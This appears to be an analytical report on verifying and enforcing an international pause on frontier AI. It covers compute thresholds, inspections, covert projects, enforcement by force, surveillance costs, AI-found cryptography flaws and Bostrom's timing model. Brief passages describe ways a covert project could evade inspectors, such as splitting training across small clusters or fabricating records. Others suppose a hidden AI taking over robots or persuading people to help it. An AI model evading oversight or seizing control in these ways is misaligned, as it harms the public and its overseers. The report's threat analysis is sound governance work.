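Large data centres are also hard to hide. One H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, draws 700 watts, about as much as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them uses as much power as a small city. Satellites can detect the transmission lines and waste heat, and would detect the digging if an operator buried the lines. Someone might also hide chips in a factory that already uses a lot of power, such as an aluminium smelter, so Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter.

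Smaller sites are harder to find. The table shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each size of cluster would be to find, and how long each would take to train a model. They measure clusters in *H100-equivalents* (one is the computing power of a single H100 chip) and training in operations (single steps of arithmetic). The times for 10^26 operations assume the chips run at the same speed.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^24 operations | Time for 10^26 operations | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
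|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Easy |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 4 months | Probably easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 4 months | 32 years | Perhaps quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Difficult |

Inspectors would need to find the chips, and according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of an earlier report on verification, it also helps to know how people use them and what the resulting AI can do. They could live on site, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use, and rerun some of an operator's declared work to check that the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when running a finished one, so a data centre with slow cables could serve customers but would struggle to train large models.

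Devices built into the chips might eventually do this monitoring remotely. Scher and colleagues expect reliable ones to take two to five years to develop, and until then any chip that nobody could monitor would have to stay switched off. IFP, an American think tank, wants government and industry to start now by building a fully verifiable data centre. Verification would still not cover some uses of AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

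### The terms of the draft treaty

The United States and China would lead the coalition in Scher and colleagues' treaty. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only unanimously. A technical body would run the inspections.

The treaty would forbid training runs of more than 10^24 operations. By 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek had already used about three times that for its V3 model. Developers could train existing models further with up to 10^23 operations. For any run above 10^22, a developer would have to hand over its code and data in advance, use only methods on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

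The same rules would apply to alignment researchers, though the technical body could make exceptions for work such as safety evaluations. A new alignment method that involved retraining a large model might have to wait to be added to the list.

Each country would have 120 days to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and register it. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely break the registration rule by accident. A cluster of that size could perform 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to perform 10^24.

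The first version of this rule had a loophole. Someone could have split thousands of chips into small groups, each below the limit, and trained one model across all of them over the internet. The treaty already banned this, but if inspectors found a site, its owner could have denied doing anything wrong. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes simulations of this tactic and a fix, which is to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This nearly doubles the cost of cheating and raises the number of sites needed fivefold, to tens of thousands, each of which technicians would have to visit.

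The treaty would also restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites, and on more powerful AI chips. Countries could not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body prohibited. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Inspectors would interview former AI researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in companies that used to develop AI. Scher and colleagues think this monitoring is manageable because the top companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

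A country that suspected a hidden site could ask for a *challenge inspection*. The host would have to open the site within 24 hours, and no country would face more than 20 challenge inspections a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each one unanimously, so the United States and China could each veto inspections of their own territory. A veto would alarm the other country, which still wouldn't know what was in the building. Scher and colleagues expect the two countries' intelligence agencies to keep watching each other anyway, and their proposal would give whistleblowers protection and asylum.

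### What would happen to a cheat

A country accused of cheating would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. The other members could then use trade restrictions, asset restrictions and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, any member could sabotage a project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would agree not to retaliate. This would apply to countries outside the treaty too. A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but would first have to give up or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

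In a post for MIRI about covert projects, Scher says he thinks leaders who believed that superintelligence would probably kill everyone would do almost anything to stop it, an attitude he calls "verification at gunpoint". When a reader asked how they would stop a Latin American drug cartel from building it, Scher replied that governments would crack down on chip smuggling, that few people know how to build frontier AI, and that those people would face strong social pressure not to join a cartel. Another MIRI post argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could enforce the treaty without every country joining.

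Enforcing a pause by force is plausible against cartels and small countries, but much less so against the United States or China. Scher and colleagues' precedents for force include the Stuxnet cyberattack that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, the bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and has put up with sanctions ever since. The United States could not bomb a Chinese data centre nearly as confidently as it bombed Iraq or Iran. Scher and colleagues mention a less violent option, in which each side installs switches that can permanently shut down the other's clusters, but they left it out of their draft agreement.

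### Limits on compute go out of date

A limit on training operations is a substitute for a limit on capability, because nobody can reliably predict before training what a model will be able to do. It becomes a worse substitute as methods improve. On 4 December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10^26 operations. He added that outsiders had typically overestimated the number.

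California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The law imposes duties on any company with at least one such model, but a rule that applied only to such models would not cover most of those Anthropic released in 2026.

The day after Kaplan's post, LessWrong user backslashN (2026, *backslashN's Shortform*) called it "really bad news" for agreements that rely on checking compute. They argued that publishing new methods was safe in AI 2040 only because governments would be monitoring every cluster large enough to use them, and that smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous, if they weren't already. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" allows for exceptions, and that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

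Scher guesses that inspectors would miss between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents. At the speeds in the table, even 10,000 could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about four months. Building a frontier model could take the owner longer, because developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments before the final run. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. But an owner who already had the right methods, whether stolen or published, could skip many of those experiments.

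The treaty's limit of 10^24 operations is a hundred times lower than 10^26 and would stay effective for longer. Scher and colleagues assume that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need only 10^24 in a little over four years, or in about two and a half years if the cut were sixfold. The head of the technical body could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it.

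Lowering the training limit would mean lowering the limit on unregistered clusters too. If the cluster limit fell threefold each year, it would drop from 16 H100s to about five after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to look for single chips and, eventually, home computers. This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research, even though they call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea".

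A limit could instead apply to some measure of the model itself. Pachocki, to whom Kaplan was replying, had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Better training methods wouldn't make such a limit obsolete. But satellites can't measure pretraining loss, and inspectors would need access to the model, so rival countries would still have to find the chips first.

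### Research that inspectors can't see

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide forbidden research. The Soviet Union was among the first members of the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975 and had no inspectors to enforce it. By then the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation that developed biological weapons. The wider programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no inside account of Biopreparat until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

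A pause on AI development might be easier to verify than the ban on biological weapons, because the treaty Scher and colleagues propose would have inspectors, which the Biological Weapons Convention lacks, and a large AI project needs chips that are much rarer than laboratory equipment. But the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme employed tens of thousands of people and ran for about 15 years before a senior defector exposed it. A covert AI project might need only a few hundred people and a few years.

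How much the chip rules would slow such a project depends on how much research needs many chips. Scher cites early research in which about two-thirds of recent innovations could be developed and tested with less computing power than 16 H100s provide, so chip controls alone would block only about a third. This seems to conflict with Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most progress depends on scale. Both findings could be right if researchers can invent a method on a few chips but can't tell how good it is until they test it on many. The approved list would keep a covert project from testing its ideas in large runs on monitored chips, so it could use only the chips it has hidden.

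Scher says MIRI doesn't yet have a good definition of restricted research and hasn't settled how to verify a ban on it. He is hopeful because progress depends on relatively few people. His rough guess is that if the top 500 researchers stopped, progress in methods would fall to about a third of its current rate.

That estimate assumes that people do the research. In November 2025, Scher didn't think AI was good enough to drive progress, and he warned that verification would become harder once it was. Nine months later, by Anthropic's estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's research and development. Watching 500 people achieves less if a covert project can run thousands of copies of a model released before the pause. Inspectors would have to check how people were using existing models, as well as whether anyone was training new ones. Scher and colleagues say this would require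 more invasive controls, which they give as a reason to stop before AI can do much of the research.

### How soon a hidden project could catch up

Suppose everyone else freezes and a covert project keeps improving its methods. If it has a share *s* of the leader's compute, and better methods divide the compute needed by *a* each year, it matches the frozen frontier after

*years to catch up = log(1/s) ÷ log(a)*

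| Covert project's compute | Compute needs halve every 8 months | Compute needs fall sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the leader's | 2.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 1% of the leader's | 4.4 years | 2.6 years |

Carlsmith does the same calculation at the slower rate, and the result is one of his biggest reasons for doubting international restraint. Even the faster rate may underestimate how quickly a project can progress when it only has to repeat what others have done. A December 2025 notice from MIRI describes an analysis suggesting that this catch-up progress is much faster than many people expected.

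However, a hidden project would probably improve its methods more slowly than the rates in the table, which come from an entire industry with many thousands of researchers learning from one another and enough chips to test their ideas. In Greenblatt's model of software progress, a project with a tenth of the researchers and a tenth of the compute would improve its methods at a tenth of the speed, so it would need about 13 years to catch up instead of 1.3. A hidden project would also lose chips as they wore out, and it couldn't easily replace them.

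Whether the answer is closer to one year or thirteen depends largely on where the covert project gets its methods. If legal research continues and everyone can read it, the project can use that work and needs few researchers of its own. It also needs few if its spies are good or if AI does most of the research. A pause that allows open research therefore gives a covert project much of what it lacks. This is a serious objection to AI 2040's transparency rule unless governments also manage to slow the research down.

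A project that violated a pause would not cause a catastrophe just by catching up with the most advanced existing AI, because the world would have lived with AI at that level for years by then. Going further would be dangerous, because the project would have to decide how far to trust its AI, and whether to let it build a successor, with few safety researchers and no outside checks.

The coalition might not know how far a secret AI project had progressed. Some people have suggested that it run a closely supervised "shadow" project, with about as many chips as a cheat might have, to see what such a project could achieve. Scher can't decide whether this is sensible. It sometimes reminds him of chasing "a ghost off of a cliff" and sometimes of routine security testing.

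### Who approves the next step

Most plans for a pause expect development to resume, so someone must decide when resuming is safe. Within one country, this is a familiar task. A company submits a *safety case*, its evidence and argument that its next system won't cause a disaster, to a regulator that doesn't build AI and has rules against leaking secrets. Carlsmith compares this to how aviation regulators certify aircraft without building any.

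In a pause involving rival countries, safety cases could reveal one country's training methods to another. Suppose an American developer seeks approval from an international body. To judge the safety case, the body's staff may need to know exactly how the developer trains its models. If some of the staff are Chinese, or secretly work for China, the American government will assume that everything they read reaches the Chinese government. It will also suspect that China has a covert project that could use the information immediately. Every safety case could therefore help a covert project catch up and shorten the time for which the pause is safe.

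The same conflict already arises inside the United States. Anthropic said that its redactions to METR's report were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". American readers may trust an independent nonprofit without seeing what was redacted. China's government would have less reason to accept a redacted report from an American evaluator, and the same would be true of the United States and a Chinese evaluator.

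Carlsmith describes several possible solutions, none of them easy. Countries could share all their methods, as in AI 2040, but the leader would give up its advantage. They could stop approving anything, but the pause would then become a halt. AI might one day check a safety case and report only whether it passed, but both sides would have to trust that AI. Or one country could impose the rules on everyone else and approve its own systems.

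The treaty Scher and colleagues propose mostly postpones the problem. Inspectors from both countries would see all the code for any run above 10^22 operations, but that code would contain only approved methods, so it should reveal little that is new. Lifting the restrictions would be harder. The conditions they suggest for doing so include years of demonstrated success at solving alignment problems and a single development project under worldwide monitoring.

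In AI 2040, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, governments can read the research but have no fixed procedure for settling disputes about it. In 2031 a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators think this is fine, but American regulators want it banned. The two presidents bargain, threaten and yell at each other until Xi agrees to a ban. A blogger who reviewed the scenario objected that nobody would sign such a deal without knowing how disagreements would be settled, since each side could destroy the other's computing power. He pointed out that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect incoming missiles, whereas the evidence that an AI project had become dangerous might be the verdict of a panel of experts known for disagreeing.

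One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be much better than none, and invited the critic to propose a better one. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that better procedures would be enough. Inspectors can report whether a country is following the rules only after its government has accepted them. Washington is likely to refuse the plan because it gives Chinese companies algorithms and time to catch up, while Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment.

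### A method that needs few chips

All of this assumes that dangerous AI will keep needing a lot of compute. The critic in the AI Futures Project discussion who wanted AI research kept secret expected that a very efficient method would make limits on data centres almost useless.

Scher and colleagues point out that people learn from far less data than current AI does, so much more efficient methods must be possible. They also note that progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer cut the compute needed about sevenfold, worth roughly two years of ordinary progress. They concede that an entirely different approach to AI, needing far fewer chips, could defeat their proposed agreement.

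One commenter thought a small laboratory was unlikely to make such a discovery because about 90% of progress in methods depends on scale, but he called this an important point of disagreement. Another pointed out that AI 2040 would also slow research on methods. Kokotajlo was open to restricting what researchers may tell one another, if there were enough political support and some way to limit the damage to free speech and public debate.

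A third commenter argued that a clever AI in a basement wouldn't necessarily be a catastrophe. Unless it could invent something like invincible microscopic robots, it would have to build factories, robots and drones before it could defeat anyone, and other countries would notice and bomb them. He thought this defence would work better in a world that had dismantled its chip industry than in AI 2040, where a hidden AI could take over existing robots and data centres. Bombing would give little protection against an AI that persuades people to help it or uses a biological weapon.

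Scher and colleagues would restrict research early and narrowly, before anyone finds the method. This might delay the discovery for years, but nobody can say how many. If someone published the method, inspectors would have to watch ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong.

### What closing the gaps would cost

Carlsmith thinks governments could police chips with measures that are only somewhat frightening. But he thinks they would need a system of surveillance that "quickly becomes extremely scary in itself" to be highly confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret research.

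Critics of AI 2040 object to the surveillance its plan would allow. One blogger argues that governments could tap the cables of nearly every data centre and read what people asked AI to do, in a world where almost all business and politics went through AI. The plan would forbid companies to keep some users' conversations, but the full guarantee would cover only 100,000 H100-equivalents out of as many as 100 billion, or about one in a million. He found nothing in the plan to stop a government from dropping that guarantee too.

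The author replied that the other plans, except perhaps a total shutdown, would leave people more exposed, since fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about it. He said the plan would still work if much more AI use were private and developers could keep releasing open-weight models. Another commenter thought that no plan short of a shutdown could prevent a concentration of power. He argued that for any plan that spreads power widely, there is a similar one that leaves power with the governments and companies in charge, and that they would choose that one.

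Scher and colleagues' treaty would require less surveillance. Inspectors would need to know whether chips are training a new model, and they can often tell without reading anyone's conversations. But this works only while existing models are too weak to do much AI research, so a pause that starts later would need more surveillance. The treaty also restricts researchers, who could face prison for teaching or publishing prohibited material. And it gives two governments control over everyone else's AI, because the Executive Council can amend the treaty without the other members' consent.

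They answer that the alternative is worse, since between one and ten people might control a private company's superintelligence, with little public oversight. A halt would give countries time to decide how to govern it. Carlsmith agrees that unrestrained development concentrates power too, and he suggests spreading oversight across several independent bodies, publishing what they do, and setting an expiry date for their powers. This would make a permanent tyranny less likely, but it could also end the restrictions suddenly, after developers had built up years of unused methods and chips.

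A council that can forbid training runs has much less power than the owner of the only superintelligence, and the council's members can walk out or lose an election. By that comparison, the treaty looks safer than an unrestrained race. The comparison is much less favourable if one country uses its own advanced AI to gain overwhelming military force and then enforces the pause alone. Carlsmith worries most about this version, because one government would both decide who may build AI and own the most powerful AI.

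## What defenders lose when stronger AI is delayed

A treaty that stops frontier development also keeps the next model from people who would have used it to protect others, such as security teams and public health laboratories. Attackers lose less, because they can keep using the models that existed when the pause began, including open-weight models that no government can recall, and some may get better ones from a covert project.

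A pause that binds everyone also keeps the next model from attackers. Defenders lose only if that model would have helped them more than it helped attackers, or if they would have had it first. The evidence on this is much better for computer security than for biology or the inspection of AI projects.

### Finding and fixing software flaws

AI that finds software flaws helps both software makers, who can fix them, and attackers, who can use them to break in. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* says that the company showed at the launch of Claude Mythos Preview that the model could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape".

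After finding a flaw, a defender must write a fix, test it, and persuade everyone who runs the program to install it. An attacker needs only one valuable machine where the fix hasn't been installed. But defenders can search a program for flaws before releasing it, and a fix protects every machine it is installed on.

Mythos Preview's work on HAWK is a good example of AI helping defenders. HAWK is a *digital signature* scheme, a way to prove who sent a message and that nobody has altered it. The US standards institute, NIST, was considering it as a future standard. The model found a much better attack on it in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. No production system was using HAWK, so the discovery exposed a weak design before anyone depended on it. The model also sped up an attack on a version of the AES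 cipher with seven rounds of scrambling, but the attack doesn't threaten the full version, which has ten.

Human experts still had to check the work. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to confirm, because anyone could run the code for a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but experts must check that it proves the right claim. If AI finds flaws faster than people can confirm and correct them, a stronger model may lengthen the backlog more than it improves security, and a slower pace would let people catch up.

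Attackers have also gained a great deal. Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of its open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, but the model is still good at hacking, and a pause starting now would leave it in circulation. OpenAI judged that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, and at first let only trusted testers use the strongest of those abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

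In August, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). They named hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later predicted AI-powered attacks on the country's critical infrastructure within two years. In NCSC's *Cyber chief*, the agency blamed years of "tech on the cheap" for leaving old weaknesses that AI could uncover. Both warnings are forecasts, and some of the companies that issued the first one sell the AI that defenders would buy.

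The signatories also argued that AI was giving defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. They urged organisations to use this "defenders' window", a phrase quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). The window lasts while defenders have better tools than most attackers. A worldwide pause could extend it, because organisations could keep fixing old systems while attackers' models did not improve. If only the leading American companies paused, the window would close as other developers caught up.

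### Countering biological threats

Defenders against a biological attack need to detect an outbreak early and then produce vaccines or drugs. AI could help with both, but a drug designed by AI must still pass safety trials. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Regulators can move much faster in an emergency, as they did with Covid vaccines, but an attacker needs no approval.

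Amodei suggests that AI could replace some of the slow steps, for example by predicting whether a drug is toxic or choosing the right dose. He adds that reforming the approval process might help biodefence. Governments could make many of those reforms during a pause. If the approval process is the main obstacle, delaying a stronger model sets defenders back less than its ability to design drugs would suggest.

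Researchers know little about how much AI helps attackers or defenders. Sumnima Singh, writing in the same magazine as Pimpale (2026), points out in *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* that most studies of AI and biological risk test whether models help novices. A model that does little for a novice might still help a trained biologist develop a treatment or a weapon. Tests on novices therefore can't show whether the next model would help defenders more than attackers.

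Carlsmith thinks the risk of a biological catastrophe plausibly rises as AI gives more people the ability to cause one, and that defences may not improve quickly enough to compensate. He sees this as a reason for any pause to come earlier. An early pause could keep the most dangerous AI help from spreading, while a late one would leave that help available in existing models and delay the AI that might have countered it. Someone who agrees with Barnett and Scher that biological weapons are much easier to make than to defend against should worry less about the delay, because the next model would probably help attackers more than defenders.

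### Checking that others have paused

A pause might also delay tools that would make the pause easier to enforce. Carlsmith thinks AI labour could help develop better ways to monitor chips, such as devices that report a chip's location, limit which other chips it can connect to, or certify what training it has done. If AI shortened that work from several years to one, countries could monitor chips that they would otherwise have to switch off.

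So far this benefit is hoped for but has not been measured. The AI that helped investigate the July incident at OpenAI was often unreliable, and AI could also help cheaters fabricate convincing records for inspectors. Carlsmith argues that AI labour may help restraint less than it helps alignment research, because restraint depends more on the decisions of people and governments.

Verification also depends on computer security. A camera or chip that reports to foreign inspectors needs digital signatures, so that its owner can't replace the reports with false ones. If one country secretly learned to break those signatures, it could hide an AI project by sending false reports that looked genuine. AI that found the weakness early would make a pause safer if both sides were told about it, but would make cheating easier if only one side was.

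### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

Much of the internet's security depends on *public-key cryptography*, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the holder of the matching secret key can read it. This is secure only as long as certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and nobody has proved that they are. Pimpale warned in September that AI might break public-key cryptography. Governments and companies were already moving to *post-quantum cryptography*, which uses different mathematics, because they expected future quantum computers to break the older methods.

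On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each company, while testing models it had not released, had independently discovered flaws in cryptographic methods that parts of the internet rely on. The flaws lie in the mathematics itself, so they had always existed. They don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, and the companies didn't consider them an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had promptly told the US government. They withheld their methods and moved up the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027.

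Three days earlier, the NSA, which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, had issued a warning with two other US agencies. They judged that the discoveries affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the NSA also told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the technology chief of Britain's cyber agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid. His agency had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels.

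Some headlines went further, such as Tangermann's (2026) *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*. Experts interviewed for Geller's (2026) *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to switch quickly. According to an Axios report reposted by interstice (2026), in *[Linkpost] The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, the companies believed they could plausibly crack it with enough computing power.

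#### What a pause would have changed

If governments had frozen frontier AI at the start of 2026, the companies probably wouldn't have had the models that found the weaknesses, and they would still have been planning to replace their cryptography over several years. A covert project or a foreign intelligence service could have found the same weaknesses and told nobody. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, asks whether the NSA already knew about them, which nobody without access to classified information can answer. If any government did know, a pause would have prolonged a danger the public didn't know about.

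The Turing Award-winning cryptographer Goldwasser makes a similar argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She wants researchers to disclose dangerous discoveries carefully but not to slow down in making them, since adversaries might make them anyway. She has a commercial interest because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her view fits cryptographers' long practice of repeatedly attacking systems to find out which ones deserve trust.

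However, the AI that found the weaknesses might also have helped someone exploit them. American officials feared that China would steal the work, according to the Axios report. Without stronger AI, perhaps nobody would have found the weaknesses for years, and the planned switch might have made them harmless first. Soghoian expects a rushed switch to cost far more than a planned one and to risk taking down important systems. An attacker can also record encrypted messages now and read them once an attack works, so replacing the cryptography later doesn't protect messages already sent.

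An example with invented dates shows how the result depends on timing. Suppose careful developers find a weakness at the start of 2027, and emergency replacement of the affected cryptography takes 18 months. Without the warning, organisations would finish replacing it at the end of 2029. Attackers working independently could use the weakness from the start of 2028. A two-year pause delays the developers' discovery by two years, and it delays the attackers too if they obey it.

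| What happens | Careful developers find the weakness | Replacement finished | Attackers can use it | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Start of 2027 | Middle of 2028 | Start of 2028 | 6 months |
| No pause, but attackers steal the method at once | Start of 2027 | Middle of 2028 | Start of 2027 | 18 months |
| Everyone pauses for two years | Start of 2029 | End of 2029 | Start of 2030 | None |
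| Only careful developers pause | Start of 2029 | End of 2029 | Start of 2028 | 2 years |

The third row has the best result because organisations were already replacing their cryptography. If they had been doing nothing, a pause for everyone would have delayed the six months of exposure without shortening it. The fourth row is the case critics of a pause have in mind, and it is realistic if rivals ignore the pause or a covert project escapes inspection.

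In the real case, defenders had the first chance to act because the companies that made the discovery chose to report it. The defenders' head start may be short, because open-weight models trail the leading models by some months and attackers now know that there is something to find. A worldwide pause that began after the discovery would give organisations longer to replace their cryptography before models of similar ability became widely available.

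Whether further progress in AI mathematics would help defenders also depends on how well the new standards resist attack. Green wrote in July, in a passage quoted by Willison (2026), that there "could not be a better time for AI to get good at cryptanalysis", the search for ways to break codes, because the world was already changing systems. He made an exception for the possibility that AI would break the new mathematics too. Late in November, Anthropic published AI-discovered results on attacking one family of post-quantum methods. According to Goldwasser, the attack would need a quantum computer of astronomical size to threaten systems in use. If a later model found a practical attack, organisations might have no tested replacement ready, and the discovery would help attackers more than defenders.

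### Keeping defensive uses during a pause

The least disruptive exemption would let people keep using existing models for defence while a pause stopped the training of stronger ones. Software companies could search old programs for flaws, and hospitals could install the fixes. But a ban on training wouldn't limit existing models to what they can do now. If the companies are right that these models could crack encryption with more computing power, someone with a stolen model and enough chips might do it during the pause.

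According to the Axios report, the US government tried nearly the opposite approach, asking the companies to pause their work on the mathematics behind encryption while the rest of AI development continued. It is unclear whether all of them did. Defenders lose little elsewhere from a narrow pause like this, but it works only when someone has already recognised the danger. It also wouldn't stop a general model from getting better at the same mathematics through other training.

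Developers could instead give stronger models only to vetted defenders, as OpenAI did with Astra's hacking abilities. This gives defenders a head start, but someone has to choose who gets access. Soghoian says that in the cryptography case, people who knew the details were sworn to secrecy. NIST, which sets the standards for civilian cryptography, named no affected algorithms, so many engineers had to guess what to replace. The Chinese article *OA联手，挡得住AI这只“灰犀牛”吗？* (2026) reports that 21 cryptographers have formed a group to advise on how to disclose such discoveries and notify those affected. Soghoian also warns that the government's process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws favours secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on mathematics.

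Vetting users does not reduce the danger of building the model. If the model is misaligned, its developers face that danger before any defender receives it. A treaty exemption for defence would also be hard to enforce, because a rival can't easily tell whether a government is using its model to find flaws so it can fix or exploit them. Each country might claim the exemption and keep building.

A third option is to allow narrow AI, which is good at one kind of task and can't pursue broad aims. Carlsmith discusses a 2025 proposal by Anthony Aguirre to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and build "tool AI" instead. A system that predicts whether a drug is toxic would easily fit this proposal. A system that only finds software flaws is less likely to take over the world than a general one, but a criminal could still use it.

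Carlsmith sees real promise in this. He thinks there may be many ways to build useful AI that doesn't seek power, and that using such tools to reduce other dangers would strengthen the case for a slowdown. He also expects governments to be more willing to accept restraint if it still allows harmless uses. But he guesses that the trade-offs "will bite harder" than Aguirre hopes, and warns supporters of a pause against playing them down.

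The December discoveries give his doubt some support. The US agencies attributed the new risk to frontier models' general ability to solve hard mathematical problems. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, Mowshowitz (2026) treats the episode as an example of AI gaining unexpected abilities. A regulator can exempt a narrow tool built to address a known danger, but that tool may miss a weakness nobody has thought to look for.

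## How long a delay is worth its cost

Lost defences are only one of the harms of a delay. About 60 million people die each year, many from diseases that advanced AI might help cure, and a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could happen during a pause. These dangers make up the *background risk*, the yearly chance of death or catastrophe from causes other than misaligned AI. Extending a pause by a year is worthwhile if the extra year lowers the risk of the eventual handoff by more than the background risk it adds.

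Suppose the background risk is 1% a year (an invented figure). If another year of research would cut the risk of a handoff from 20% to 17%, developers should wait. If it would cut the risk only from 5% to 4.5%, they should go ahead. The decision depends on how fast the risk is falling as well as how high it is. A 50% risk that nobody knows how to reduce is no reason for a temporary pause, though it may be a reason never to hand alignment to AI.

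The rule assumes that a successful handoff would remove most of the background risk. If AI cured few diseases and prevented few wars, waiting would do less harm.

### Bostrom's model

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom models this trade-off mathematically. He counts only the interests of people alive today, mainly their life expectancy. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who can have a risky operation now, or wait for a better surgeon and perhaps die in the meantime. The operation represents launching superintelligence. Handing alignment to AI is a similar gamble because an AI that aligned its successors badly could cause the same catastrophe, although the medical benefits would come later.

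Bostrom starts by comparing launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. They would then live about 1,400 more years on average, so launching raises life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

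Those figures matter less once waiting is an option, because research can make the launch safer. Let *m₀* be the yearly chance of dying before the launch, *m₁* the chance after a successful one, and *r* the rate at which research reduces the risk. Bostrom's formula for the best delay implies that developers should launch once the risk has fallen to

*(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)*

He sets *m₀* at 1/40, or 2.5%, and *m₁* at 1/1,400, or 0.07%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and developers should launch when the risk falls to 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, that takes 9.4 years. The table gives his results for other cases.

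| Share of the risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper gives 14.3 years for the top right-hand case. A reader who recalculated it in the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* found that this was a typing error.)

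Even a very high starting risk often justifies only a short wait. If research reduces the risk quickly, the risk is soon low enough to accept, but if research hardly reduces it, waiting achieves little while people keep dying. The longest waits are justified when the starting risk is high and research is slow but still useful.

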